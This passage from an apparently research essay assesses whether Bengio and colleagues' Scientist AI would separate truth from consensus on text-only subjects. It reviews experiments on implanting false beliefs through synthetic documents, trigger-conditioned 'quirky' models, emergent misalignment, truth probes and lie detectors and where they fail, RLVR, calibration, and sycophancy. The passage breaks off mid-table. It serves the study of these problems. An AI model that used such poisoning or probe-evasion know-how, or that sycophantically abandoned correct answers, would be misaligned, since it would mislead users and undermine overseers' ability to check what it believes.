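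This neutrality is harder to maintain once the Predictor has to explain the record. If the pipeline treats "torture is wrong" as a claim about the world, Requirement 4.6 gives it a truth latent and the Predictor must assign it a probability. If it instead treats the sentence as a preference, like "Red is the best color", users can't ask whether it is true. Somebody has to choose between these treatments, and without an anchor no later evidence will show directly that the choice was wrong. Measurements can still help with the factual part of a moral argument, such as whether a policy shortens lives.

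The design depends less on moral truth than on the other two subjects. Before the system screens out dangerous predictions, people specify the harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates its probability. The Predictor often has to infer what people intend, but it doesn't have to determine what is good.

### Uncertainty and abstention as a fallback

When the evidence only weakly determines a latent's meaning, Bengio and colleagues say the system should give calibrated uncertainty or abstain. If a question has both a harmless and a hazardous reading, the hazardous one should still count towards the estimated risk. This policy is sensible for a system that blocks dangerous actions, because blocking a safe action usually does less harm than allowing a catastrophic one.

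The Predictor may be confident when it should be uncertain. An honest predictor with weak evidence would give a probability near its prior, and ordinary code could detect this and abstain. A switching predictor would instead give 0.95 whenever 95% of people agreed, and a threshold set to catch uncertain answers would miss this one.

The paper's formal definition of epistemic caution doesn't cover this case either, because it compares the Predictor with the Bayesian posterior rather than with the truth. With the parameter ρ set to 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. If the prior equates consensus with truth and the posterior is therefore 0.98, a Predictor that also answers 0.98 meets the definition.

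Bengio and colleagues also propose asking about probabilities instead of facts. It may be impossible to establish whether the mayor was ill, but whether the posterior probability of his illness lies between 0.6 and 0.7 is a mathematical question with a definite answer. Such questions can help to show how far the network is from the posterior it is meant to approximate, but not how far that posterior is from the truth.

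The surrounding code would be a more reliable safeguard if it kept its own record of which subjects have anchors and limited the system's confidence on the others, whatever the Predictor returns. But most of what people want to ask about is text-only. A system that abstained on all such subjects would be of little use as a general predictor, and as a safety filter it might block almost anything that depended on what people intend.

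Bengio and colleagues also reply that drift in meaning is dangerous only if the errors fit together in a way that lets a harmful plan through. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors and get no reward in training. This is a reasonable argument against a hidden plan, but errors that follow common opinion all lean the same way without any plan. If nearly everyone wrongly believed that a certain official was honest, the system could underestimate the risk of every proposal to give him more power. The paper's safety guarantee does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data.

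### Tests for carry-over

Remark 4.12 suggests comparisons between the two formats and checks on paraphrase, translation and contradiction. It also suggests that developers read samples from the Explainer to see whether it explains assertions with facts about the world.

A Predictor that fails these tests has a problem, but one that passes may still be switching, because common opinion about the mayor is the same in French as in English, and people usually don't believe both a claim and its negation. The most relevant proposal in the remark is to test the factual format on kinds of statement that the Predictor saw mostly as communication acts during training. To score such a test, developers need to know the right answers, so they have to create an artificial text-only domain.

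They could do this by hiding one subject's measurements. For mushrooms, they would remove every assay from the training data but keep what people have written about them, train the Predictor, and ask it in factual format which species are poisonous. They would then score its answers against the hidden assays. Comparing these results with those of a second Predictor trained with the assays would show how much the missing anchors mattered.

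Counting correct answers can miss the difference between a predictor that reports opinion and one that estimates how often opinion is right. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden claims, that 99% of people believe each one, and that 800 are true. The first predictor gives each claim a probability of 0.99. The second has learned from other subjects that majorities of this kind are right 80% of the time, so it gives 0.8. Both rate every claim as probably true, so both are right 800 times. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, does separate them, with an average penalty of 1.34 bits for the first and 0.72 bits for the second.

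Developers should also look separately at claims where the majority is wrong and the remaining data give some reason to suspect it, such as disagreement from the sources with the best records on other subjects. Without such a clue, even an ideal reasoner would go along with the majority, so a model's failure to spot the error would not be a sign of collapse.

Hiding the measurements completely is difficult, because people write about them. A newspaper article that mentions an assay puts its result back into the training data as testimony, and common opinion may already have changed in response. Developers could avoid this by training only on records from before an instrument existed and scoring the answers against what it later showed. For example, claims about who somebody's father was depended mostly on what people said until laboratories could compare DNA. This test would also be closer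 to a real text-only subject, since nobody could check the claims at the time.

Every subject in such a test must eventually be checkable, so the sample is still unrepresentative. It is also small, because each hidden subject counts as only one trial of carry-over. A Predictor that passed on ten subjects chosen at random from some group could still fail on up to 26% of that group, at 95% confidence. The group can't include moral claims or events that left no trace. Hiding subjects that differ more and more from the anchored ones would at least show whether performance declines as the difference grows.

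In the April 2026 interview, Bengio described plans to fine-tune existing language models and to train small ones, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch. Small models trained from scratch would suit the held-out test better, because an existing model has probably already been trained on text about the assays. Removing the assays from the new training data would not erase what the model had already learned about them.

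## Experiments with source labels and truth probes

Hiding one subject's measurements would test carry-over in a Scientist AI. Researchers have already run related experiments on ordinary language models, which have no truth latent. In some, they label the training text by source and measure whether the model comes to rely on one source more than another. In others, they search a trained model's internal numbers for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

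### Learning which label to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came close to testing carry-over directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases such as "xyz".

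Some training records were definitions, which gave a tag, an alias and a name, for example "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The tags were random strings, so the model had no way of knowing beforehand which one marked a reliable source. Training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the same aliases. For 1,000 aliases with the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person named in the definition. For another 1,000 with the unreliable tag, they never did.
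2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 for each tag, without any questions about them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first.

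In this experiment, the questions and answers serve as anchors, the tags are the sources, and the new aliases are claims that the model has seen only asserted. The result shows that ordinary training can produce carry-over through source reliability, but the effect was far weaker than Bayes' rule implies. After 1,000 definitions, all correct, a reasoner who started with no idea how reliable the source was would expect the next definition to be right with probability 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. After 1,000 wrong definitions, that probability would be 0.1%.

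The model departed from good reasoning in two other ways. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags right about 95% of the time, the model was influenced more by a definition with the reliable tag that the answers contradicted than by one with the unreliable tag that the answers supported. And when they introduced a third tag in the second stage, the model named the new people better from definitions with this unfamiliar tag than from definitions with the tag that had always been right. They could not explain this result, but it disappeared when they trained on both stages' data at once.

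In the questions about names, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B".

The model may not have stored the source of each definition. With the standard word order, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could not tell which tag had accompanied an alias's definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore think the model is unlikely to look up the tag when it answers. It seems instead to learn more from one kind of text during training. A Bayesian predictor would store the claim and its source separately, so it could revise the claim if the source later proved unreliable.

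The "anchors" in this experiment were text. The questions and answers came from a database of notable people, and a definition counted as correct if it agreed with them. If the answers had contained popular errors, the model would have learned to rely on whichever tag marked the definitions that repeated them. Each alias had only one definition, so there was no consensus that could differ from the truth. Both stages concerned famous people, so the experiment tested new claims about a subject the model had already been trained on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect with books and films, with other models, and weakly in a small model trained from scratch on numbers, but each experiment used only one kind of material.

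*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests a wider generalization, with records of past accuracy given in the prompt instead of in training. It gives fictional informants identical records and measures how much these affect a language model's trust in a natural and a spiritual explanation of the same event. Neither explanation is true or false within the task, so the experiment can measure how far the model extends its trust because of a good record, but not whether it should extend it that far.

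### Web addresses as source labels

Developers of ordinary language models have tried something similar to the source labels on communication acts during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) speeds up training by putting each document's web address in front of it, then leaves the addresses out at the end of training so that the model also works without them. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that they help mainly by grouping documents by source, so the model doesn't need to recognise website names.

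In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens of text labelled with web addresses matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion tokens. Labels giving a document's topic or educational quality did not noticeably speed up training. A pipeline that rates sources might therefore help a model less than one that identifies them, at least for predicting text.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden properties behind every text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from short prompts, but did comparably well with longer ones. A question in factual syntax is usually short and names no source, so Scientist AI's developers would need to check for the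 same weakness.

These pretraining experiments contain no anchors, and they measure how well a model predicts text or performs on standard tests. A model can use a source label, such as the Flat Earth Society's web address, to predict flat-Earth pages better without learning that the pages are wrong.

### Flooding a model with false documents

Fornasiere and colleagues imagined someone flooding the internet with flat-Earth text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this on a small scale with other falsehoods. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each falsehood, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture.

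The resulting models usually used the falsehood in practical tasks and in estimates of related quantities, and often defended it over several turns against another model that pointed out contradictions. Telling them that their training had included something false, and that they should reason from first principles, made only a slight difference. The method worked less well for falsehoods that conflict with basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity instead of the inverse-square law. Many more facts in the rest of a model's training data depend on gravity than on events in last year's news. This fits the argument by Bengio and colleagues that the facts connected to a claim help determine whether it is true.

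Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the sources seemed, rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. They found no difference in how strongly the model accepted the falsehood. Clear repetition and consistency between documents mattered much more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags did have an effect, probably because the tags had a track record in the same training data, on the same kind of claim. If so, naming the source of each communication act won't by itself teach a network to discount bad sources.

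In these experiments the documents presented their falsehoods as fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a small test of explicit denial. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and left out the first stage. The "is" statements had more influence when the researchers asked for the alias's name, but not when they asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. Perhaps neither kind of statement affected those answers much, or perhaps the denial still linked the alias to the person.

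That second possibility matters for contextualization because the record "the Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" contains every word of the false claim. Developers could test this with Slocum and colleagues' method by embedding each of the 40,000 documents in a statement that somebody published it, training on these records, and checking whether the model still treats the false claim as true. A second version could add that the source is unreliable.

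*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on the opposite kind of label. Before each document written as if some false fact were true, the prompt stated that fact inside a special "facts" tag. The trained models accepted false facts better than the original model did when simply told them, but abandoned them more readily under repeated challenge than models trained with Slocum and colleagues' method. The tag resembles factual syntax because it marks content to be treated as true, but a format for facts gets its meaning from the records developers put in it, and these models learned the tag's meaning entirely from falsehoods.

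Direct questions can exaggerate how far a falsehood has spread through a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned eight models on false documents about capital cities. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game where the same knowledge should have guided their choices, false choices rose by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching true documents. Slocum and colleagues found much stronger effects on practical tasks, and attribute how deeply their models accepted the falsehoods mainly to the variety of the documents. Developers who ask a Predictor only about a claim may learn little about the probabilities it gives to related claims.

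### Why a text predictor might represent truth

All these experiments started from a claim that the researchers controlled. To find out whether a model distinguishes truth in general, researchers need some reason to think that it represents truth internally, and a way to examine that representation.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small network to give one reason why language models learn to separate true statements from false ones. In its artificial data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Real text would have the same pattern if careful writers are careful throughout. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of passage can predict the next statement better. The small network first memorised individual facts, then much more slowly learned to separate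 true statements from false ones. But it can only compare a statement with what it has memorised, so it would probably classify a popular error as true if it had memorised that error as a fact.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether text prediction favours truth when errors are as common as correct answers. He trained models from scratch on text that gave both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

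When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct share was 43.5–48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the different lengths of the solutions. The models therefore showed no preference for the correct rule, as one would expect from text predictors without anchors, even in mathematics, where a short program could have checked every answer. The result also weakens the hope that models will favor a true rule simply because it is easier to learn. However, his false rules were also simple, unlike many popular errors.

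### How a truth probe works

When a language model processes a statement, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers collect statements labelled true or false, record the activations at the end of each statement, and fit the formula

p = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations minus its average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ turns that sum into a probability that the statement is true. The weights define a "truth direction", and statements whose activations lie further along it get a higher probability.

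Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones has an AUROC of 0.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that probes trained on simple true and false statements also worked on other topics and sentence structures. But in *Still no lie detector for language models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that an earlier set of probes failed when they added "not" to the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) suggest a partial explanation in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary statements at layers 4 to 10 scored near 0 on negated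 ones, meaning they got almost all of them backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated statements. The early-layer probes had therefore probably picked up a feature that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

Alex Mallen and colleagues made the test harder with "quirky" language models, which they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their probes could often still recover the right answer, even for questions harder than those in the probes' training data. The probes could therefore often distinguish the truth from what one character would say. But the researchers had invented the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes can distinguish the truth from an error that runs through the model's original training text.

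### Truth and consensus give the same score

A probe that tracks common belief does as well on ordinary facts as one that tracks truth, just as a collapsed truth latent does.

Suppose common belief is wrong about 1% of the statements in a test. A perfect truth probe would score 100%, and a perfect consensus probe would score 99%. Real probes also make random errors, at a rate nobody knows in advance. A score of 96% could come from a truth probe that errs on 4% of statements, or from a consensus probe that departs from common belief on 3.1%. A larger test of the same sort of statements would measure the probe's accuracy more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

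Testing a probe on twenty statements that most people get wrong would almost certainly show whether it tracks truth or consensus. A truth probe would classify about 19 of them correctly, and a consensus probe would average fewer than one.

The labels used in training have the same limitation. Suppose researchers label 1,600 statements by measurement and again by opinion poll. If common belief is wrong about 1% of them, the two sets of labels differ on only 16 statements, and probes trained on each set will probably be almost identical.

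Well-known misconceptions make a better test, but a probe that classifies "we use only a tenth of our brains" as false could still be tracking scientific opinion rather than truth. To rule that out, researchers need to test the probe on claims that experts got wrong in the model's training text and that a later measurement corrected.

### Results across subjects and formats

One experiment did train its probes on labels that a program could verify. Poulis and colleagues generated true equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and false versions whose answers were off by 1 to 10, then tested the probes on statements about cities. The table gives some of their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all at the same layer.

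| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Which country cities are in | 0.96 |
| The same, when the prompt asks whether the statement is correct | Which country cities are in | 1.00 |
| Counting how many of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting how many of five cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.82 |

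The top row looks like transfer from a domain with anchors to one without them. A probe fitted to 700 equations ranked statements about cities almost perfectly, though arithmetic and geography have little in common. This is good evidence that the model's representation of correctness is partly general. But people rarely hold false beliefs about 37 + 15 or about which country contains Paris, so "true" and "what people would say" are the same in both domains.

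The bottom two rows show that transfer can fail even within one subject. The probe trained on statements about two cities did badly on statements about five, although a probe trained on five-city statements found a usable signal. Probes trained on equations with one operation also did worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can recall the answer without intermediate steps. Many questions about intentions and history need several steps of inference.

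Results from other comparisons are also mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on short question-answering tasks. It warns that these probes may measure something other than truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions but generally not to other kinds of task.

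Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both patterns are real, because a model can have general and subject-specific truth directions at the same time. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

The subjects Ying and colleagues chose make the result harder to interpret as evidence about truth. The statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor is correct only because Tolkien wrote it. The ethical examples are actions "generally recognized as ethical", so their labels reflect consensus by definition. People's acceptance could be all that the five sets of correct statements have in common. A language model wrote most of the statements, and the team removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand, so claims that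 people dispute or usually get wrong are even less likely to appear.

The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Here the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer after a user claimed expertise and gave a different one. The test distinguishes the model's first answer from the user's opinion, and both could be wrong. Chat fine-tuning seems to have made the problem worse, since similar probes scored 0.74 on the version without it.

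A probe trained on every type of data together, including the sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. So a general direction existed, but the researchers did not find it using labels from ordinary facts. This is discouraging for carry-over, because nobody can supply reliable labels on a text-only subject. In an 8-billion-parameter model, pushing the activations along a general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, whereas pushing them along most subject-specific directions made it better. A direction that a probe can use may therefore have little to do with how the model chooses its answers.

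### Claims that people once believed

Past errors provide statements on which truth and common belief differed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used them in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to study language models that play historical characters. For a model playing Darwin, one statement was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which Victorian physicists accepted. They compared such claims with falsehoods that the character would have rejected on the same topics. They wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters, and used probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

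The scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in character raised the score of once-believed falsehoods by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86 after the training. Falsehoods that nobody had believed scored nearly as high as the once-believed ones, so plausible wording explains the scores better than the idea that the probe partly tracks old opinion.

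Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell the once-believed falsehoods from the others. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 0 is exactly perpendicular. They take this as evidence that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say. The cosine alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a model with 8,192 activations per layer typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, and Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicts only moderately well whether one probe will work on another's data. The truth probe's similar scores for the two kinds of falsehood are more convincing.

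The experiment therefore gives some evidence that truth probes don't follow past consensus. It can't show whether they follow current consensus, because modern sources also reject the aether.

Other kinds of training moved the truth representation much further than role-play did. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general. In these models, the truth scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The Llama version also defended 56% of its false claims when challenged, against 14% for the model trained to answer in character. A probe checked before such training could therefore give misleading results afterwards.

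### When the training text is wrong

Slocum and colleagues' false documents provide a more direct test, because the researchers know the text is wrong and the model has learned from it. They trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied them to the implanted falsehoods. For most kinds of falsehood, the probes usually classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. The exceptions were mainly falsehoods that conflict with basic science.

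In these cases the probe followed the claims in the recent training text. The probe's labels were correct but concerned other subjects, so they provided no evidence that the documents about cakes were wrong. This resembles the bottom row of a flat-Earth table after collapse, although an ordinary language model never had a truth latent that could collapse.

A more demanding probe partly recovered the difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts into a smaller model, then trained a probe to separate true from false statements, including implanted ones, on all but one subject. On the subject left out, the probe could usually recognise an implanted falsehood. It failed on every falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about somewhat earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have relied on words expressing surprise,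 which were unusually common in the synthetic documents, rather than on anything about truth.

Conversation can also move a probe's output. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, then applied the same probe, unchanged, after the user replied. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the output moved with the answer the model kept. The paper cites another study in which one model's assertion shifted its partner's internal representation of whether a claim was true. Some movement is reasonable, because an informed partner's word is evidence. To find out whether the representation merely tracked the partner's opinion, researchers would need to vary the partner's reliability and check whether the size of the shift changes too.

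Many probe studies instead aim to detect when a model contradicts its normal answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question on which the model's normal answer is wrong. This makes sense for studying lies, but it also removes all the claims on which the model has adopted a popular error. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) keeps the model's mistakes and finds that probes predict whether the model will take an answer back. The paper suggests that the probes capture the model's own belief, which can differ from the truth. Such a probe could expose a system that hides what it has worked out, as in the human simulator problem, but it could not correct a system that had learned to believe a common mistake.

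Researchers could combine the best parts of these designs by training a small model from scratch on text in which most sources repeat certain errors. They could then fit a probe to program outputs and measurements on some subjects and test it on the errors in others. Half of the anchored claims on the training subjects should contradict the majority, so that the labels distinguish truth from consensus. Krestnikov's models show that developers can control the text this tightly, and Poulis and colleagues' equations show that correct labels can be generated with little effort. As in the test with hidden measurements, the model would also need some evidence that the majority was wrong on the test subjects, such as dissent from sources with good records.

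## Training on checkable answers and honesty on uncheckable ones

Developers of ordinary language models already use program runs, proofs and known answers on a large scale, but as rewards instead of evidence. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem, a checker scores its final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The checker may run tests on code, pass a proof to a kernel, or compare a number with an answer key. This training has produced "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. If RLVR also made models more truthful on questions that no checker can score, that would be some evidence for carry-over.

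### What the reward teaches

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the standard reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version of the training, called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a weight:

weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

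If one attempt in four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempt, including its working, more likely and the text of the others less likely.

A Scientist AI would condition on a verified answer, which could change its estimates of related claims and of the sources that had commented on them. Under RLVR, the answer only determines which attempts training reinforces. The model has no truth latent, and the reward does not depend on comparing the right answer with what people say about the question. Like the switching predictor, a model that worked out the truth on checkable questions and repeated common opinion on all the others would earn the maximum reward. How a model behaves outside the checked subjects therefore depends on how the network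 generalizes, so RLVR is indirect evidence about carry-over.

The answer keys aren't always anchors either. Damani and colleagues trained some of their models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that people wrote from Wikipedia articles, so its answer key records what is in an encyclopedia. Even a program run can reward the wrong thing if the tests are faulty.

### From mathematics to other subjects

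Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by RLVR, and another learned by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written. The table gives some of their scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After RLVR | After imitation |
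|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA, medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA, questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval, recognising invented content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RLVR on mathematics improved performance on all of these tests, while imitation made it much worse outside science and mathematics. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 released models. They also found that RLVR changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less.

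The HaluEval result seems the closest to a measure of honesty, but the test normally asks for a yes-or-no judgment, so guessing should score about 50%. Scores of 35.7% and 2.3% suggest that the models often failed to answer in the expected form, and part of the gain may just be better instruction-following. All these tests also have answer keys that most experts would accept. The experiment is therefore evidence that reasoning skill carries over, but it isn't evidence either way about whether a model separates truth from consensus.

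Later studies disagree about how well training on mathematics transfers to other subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the least transferable subjects, while *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds it the best source of transfer of four subjects. The two papers measured transfer differently, so both could be right about the subjects they tested.

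It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the checking. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm but varying the prompts and the reward. Training on mathematics problems with a checker raised its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 79.2%. The reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, had no reference answers. On a programming test, the two versions scored 82.9% and 82.3%, up from 58.5%.

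If human preferences can produce nearly the same gains, the gains aren't evidence that checked answers taught the model anything special about truth. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correctness. Training with the checker did better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. The experiment isn't evidence for or against carry-over to uncheckable answers, but it weakens any argument that infers a better grasp of truth from better reasoning.

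### When confidence is part of the score

An honest model should at least say how unsure it is when nobody can check its answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The standard reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, does not encourage calibration, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

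Damani and colleagues therefore had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is largest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability. If that probability is 60%, the model scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

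A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt, because the penalty has no upper limit. An answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

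Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either HotpotQA or mathematics, then tested it on other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Trained on | Reward | Calibration error, same subject | Calibration error, other tests | Brier score, other tests |
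|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None yet | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None yet | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and confidence | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The correctness-only rows are evidence against carry-over. After training on HotpotQA, the model was right on 53.9% of the other questions and had a calibration error of 0.46. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. Before training they added up to about 0.93, so training made an already overconfident model almost completely overconfident. The error fell on HotpotQA itself because the model got more answers right, not because it became less confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*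 (2026) reports that RLVR on mathematics made an 8-billion-parameter model more overconfident even on mathematics, raising its overconfidence on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362.

Results from training that scores confidence support carry-over. The model's calibration error on trivia and science questions fell by nearly half, even though training never scored its confidence on them. But most of what carried over was lower confidence in general. A model that claimed 50% confidence in every answer would get a Brier score of 0.25. The model trained on HotpotQA did slightly better than that, and the one trained on mathematics did slightly worse. Some ability to tell good answers from bad ones also carried over. Given one right and one wrong answer, the HotpotQA model was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and the mathematics model about 60%.

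Scoring a model's confidence during training could make it report uncertainty about why a mayor resigned, but wouldn't train it to lower its confidence in an explanation that everybody repeats.

### Factual errors in reasoning models

Researchers often say that a model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Damani and colleagues say that reasoning models do this more than the models they started from, citing OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini among other evidence. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared several reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models gave far more untruthful answers on three tests. One test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, so it comes closer than most tests to separating truth from consensus.

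A model can become more accurate and hallucinate more at the same time. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 60 right, and declines the other 30. If training teaches it to guess on those 30 and it gets 5 right, its correct answers rise from 60 to 65 and its false ones from 10 to 35. A reward for correct answers alone would favour this change.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, though, because several of its "reasoning" models were smaller models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation caused the damage. The authors checked errors by hand and traced most of them to faulty reasoning steps. They hypothesize that rewarding only the final answer is to blame.

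*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also continuing debate about models that have been through a full course of later training. Yu, Li and colleagues surveyed 312 papers and company reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026). They searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which a specific change improved reasoning but made a model less factually reliable, and found none. Damani and colleagues did start from the same model each time in their experiment, and accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same or rose slightly after RLVR. The factual error rates are therefore weak evidence against carry-over, while the evidence on confidence is stronger.

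### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a case of confusing what someone says with what is true. A user's opinion is testimony, and it should influence a model's answer only to the extent that the user is likely to be right.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Two of the models finished with an RLVR stage. The table gives their sycophancy scores, in percent, just before and after it.

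| Behaviour | OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

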